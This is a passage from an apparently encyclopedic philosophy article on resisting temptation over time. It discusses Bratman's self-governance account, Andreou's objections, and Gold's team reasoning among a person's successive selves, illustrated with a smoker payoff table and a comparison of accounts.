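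Bratman compares this fit to how people's intentions connect when they act together. If two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and their detailed plans mesh. Similarly, when someone decides in the morning how she will handle an interview that evening, she intends to act through the intention she will have by then, and in the evening she follows through on what she decided. Bratman disagrees with McClennen that her selves strike a bargain, because the earlier self won't be there to respond if the later one breaks it. A closer comparison is generations of builders working on one cathedral.

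Bratman applies this to someone who resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party and then, at the party, judges that it would be better to drink more. If she stops at one glass, she acts against her present judgement, and if she drinks more, she breaks the continuity of her plan. Either way, she does not clearly govern herself over time. His solution is that she may care about governing herself over time for its own sake, and that this concern is part of her standpoint at the party. If the concern is strong enough, it changes what her standpoint supports, and she can then judge it best to stop at one glass. If her other concerns outweigh it, her standpoint does not support stopping.

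The same concern can discourage pointless switching. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, where neither value outweighs the other. If he chooses his mother and then changes his mind, he acts each time on something he values, but he governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first choice. The smoker who alternates between two equally good programmes for quitting therefore has some reason to stay with the one she started.

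It might also seem to support drinking the toxin, since a person who drinks it follows through on her earlier intention. Bratman avoids this result by considering what she will think at what he calls the plan's end. The partygoer can expect to regret drinking heavily but not to regret stopping at one glass. Someone who drinks the toxin can expect to regret it, because she drank it knowing that she already had the money. Bratman thinks that plans usually extend to such later reflections, so drinking doesn't fit the whole plan. If she foresees this at midnight, she still can't form the intention that would earn her the million.

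Chrisoula Andreou doubts that the main case of temptation Bratman relies on supports his conclusion. She argues that on one reading, the case either isn't clearly one of giving in to temptation or doesn't need the new kind of explanation he offers. On another reading, it raises challenges that he doesn't describe and that his solution doesn't directly address.

Another of her examples, which Thoma cites, shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone is giving in to temptation. A woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her preference during labour may better reflect what she really cares about than her resolution did. If so, she should have the epidural, and expecting to regret it would be a poor reason to refuse. Bratman's account therefore seems to need a way to tell which regrets a person should trust.

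Andreou also argues that some poor self-control comes from people micromanaging themselves, rather than from a foreign force that weakens their control. *Managing temptation*, a comment on this view, argues that Andreou's examples require both explanations.

### The person as a team over time

In the usual model of choice over time, each successive self asks what it should do now. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, adds the question "What should I, the person over time, do?" A self that asks this looks for the best combination of acts by all the selves and then does its own part. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed this kind of *team reasoning* for groups of people.

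Suppose that only today and tomorrow matter for a smoker. The self who abstains on either day loses 4, but the improvement in health is worth 3 to each of the two selves. Gold only ranks the outcomes. These figures are invented, but they follow her formula for a public goods game, in which each of n players can pay into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by f and divides it equally, so a player who pays 1 gets back f/n. Here f is 1.5 and n is 2.

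| | Tomorrow's self abstains | Tomorrow's self smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Today's self abstains | 2 for each | −1 today, 3 tomorrow |
| Today's self smokes | 3 today, −1 tomorrow | 0 for each |

If each self reasons separately, tomorrow's self smokes, because smoking leaves it better off by 1 whatever happened today. Today's self foresees this, so it expects −1 from abstaining and 0 from smoking. It smokes too, and both selves end up with 0.

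As a member of the team, today's self compares four plans. Abstaining on both days gives a total of 4, abstaining on only one day gives 2, and smoking on both gives 0. If the person's goal is the highest total, today's self abstains as its part of the best plan. Tomorrow's self can repeat the reasoning or remember the plan and follow it.

Today's self might also abstain for its own benefit if abstaining were evidence that tomorrow's self would abstain. Under EDT, abstaining is worth −1 + 3g more than smoking, where g is the evidential gap, so the gap would have to be above one third, whereas team reasoning doesn't require any gap.

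Gold leaves open how the person should rank the plans. The best plan might include an occasional lapse, which a rule demanding the same act every day would forbid. She also distinguishes team reasoning from altruism between selves. A self that cares about the others still asks which of its own acts is best given what they will do, while a team reasoner starts with the best combination of all the selves' acts.

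In her later paper, Gold uses the two levels to answer Thoma. The selves may be separate, but each is part of the same person. Gold compares them to successive governments of one country. A new government can repeal earlier laws, but it should act for the country and not only for itself. When the smoker wants the cigarette in the morning, her current self's preferences have changed, but the judgement about what is best for the person has not. If she identifies with the person, she can abstain without acting on a preference she no longer has.

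The plan can spare later selves the work of calculating it again. It may also remind a later self that she is part of a longer life and make her more likely to reason as a member of the team. This effect is causal, so an earlier self who follows CDT can count it as a reason to make the plan.

Gold accepts that smoking is also instrumentally rational for a self who doesn't identify with the person. A self can't use its goals to choose between the two perspectives, because its goals depend on the perspective it takes. If today's self should identify with the person because more selves benefit, it is unclear why she should not also identify with a family or all of humanity. Gold suggests that the answer may lie in the unity that long-term projects require, or in Bratman's concern for self-governance. Without such an answer, Gold's theory explains how it can be rational to resist temptation,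 but not why the smoker should reason in the way that leads her to resist.

The psychological evidence doesn't settle the matter. Gold cites studies by Daniel Bartels and colleagues, who found that people who felt more connected to their future selves were more willing to wait for larger rewards, and that changing this feeling also changed their patience. But people who feel more connected to their later selves may simply care more about them. Gold also notes that people with borderline personality disorder often have both an unstable sense of self and poor impulse control. But doctors use both traits to diagnose the disorder, so we should expect the traits to occur together often in patients.

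### When a later self is sure to defect

A team can include members who won't cooperate. In *restricted* team reasoning, which Gold takes from Bacharach, the others choose the best plan given what those members will do. If tomorrow's self is certain to smoke, abstaining today still gives a total of 2 instead of 0. Today's self should abstain for the person's sake, although its own payoff is then −1.

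This depends on each smoke-free day doing some good by itself. Suppose instead that the smoker benefits only if she abstains on both days. The benefit is worth 12, of which 3 goes to each of the two selves and 6 to selves later in life. Abstaining on both days gives a total of 12 − 8 = 4, but abstaining today alone gives −4, so if tomorrow's self is sure to smoke, today's should smoke too.

*Circumspect* team reasoning deals with uncertainty about the other members. If ω is the probability that tomorrow's self will reason as part of the team, the expected total from abstaining today is

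4ω − 4 × (1 − ω)

This is positive when ω is above one half. If today's act is evidence about ω, the smoker should use the value of ω given that she abstains.

Monterosso's angel tells the smoker that she will smoke every day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. The table compares what the other accounts seem to imply about abstaining today.

| Source of the reason | Does it look back or forward? | After the angel's news |
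|---|---|---|
| Ainslie's pledge | Forward to the credibility of later intentions | No reason if that credibility is fixed too |
| Gauthier's and McClennen's resolute choice | Back to a plan that was worth making | A reason only if keeping today's part still leaves her better off than having no plan |
| Holton's resolution | Back to the resolution | A reason until she reconsiders, but the news is a good ground for reconsidering |
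| Bratman's self-governance | Back to the plan and forward to regret at its end | A reason if the plan covered only today, but a doubtful one if it covered the whole month |
| Thoma's underlying desires | Neither | A reason if abstaining today is worthwhile by itself |
| Gold's team reasoning | To the best plan for the whole person, whether or not she made it earlier | A reason if abstaining today helps the person by itself |

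A resolution to abstain is useless to the smoker with a pack in the evening if the angel tells her that she will smoke in the morning unless she gives it away. She should then give the pack to her neighbour. If she is unsure whether she will smoke, Gold thinks she can rationally form the intention to abstain as a contingency plan, in case her morning self identifies with the person over time. Forming the intention may have no downside, but whether she should keep the pack still depends on how likely she is to abstain once she has formed it.
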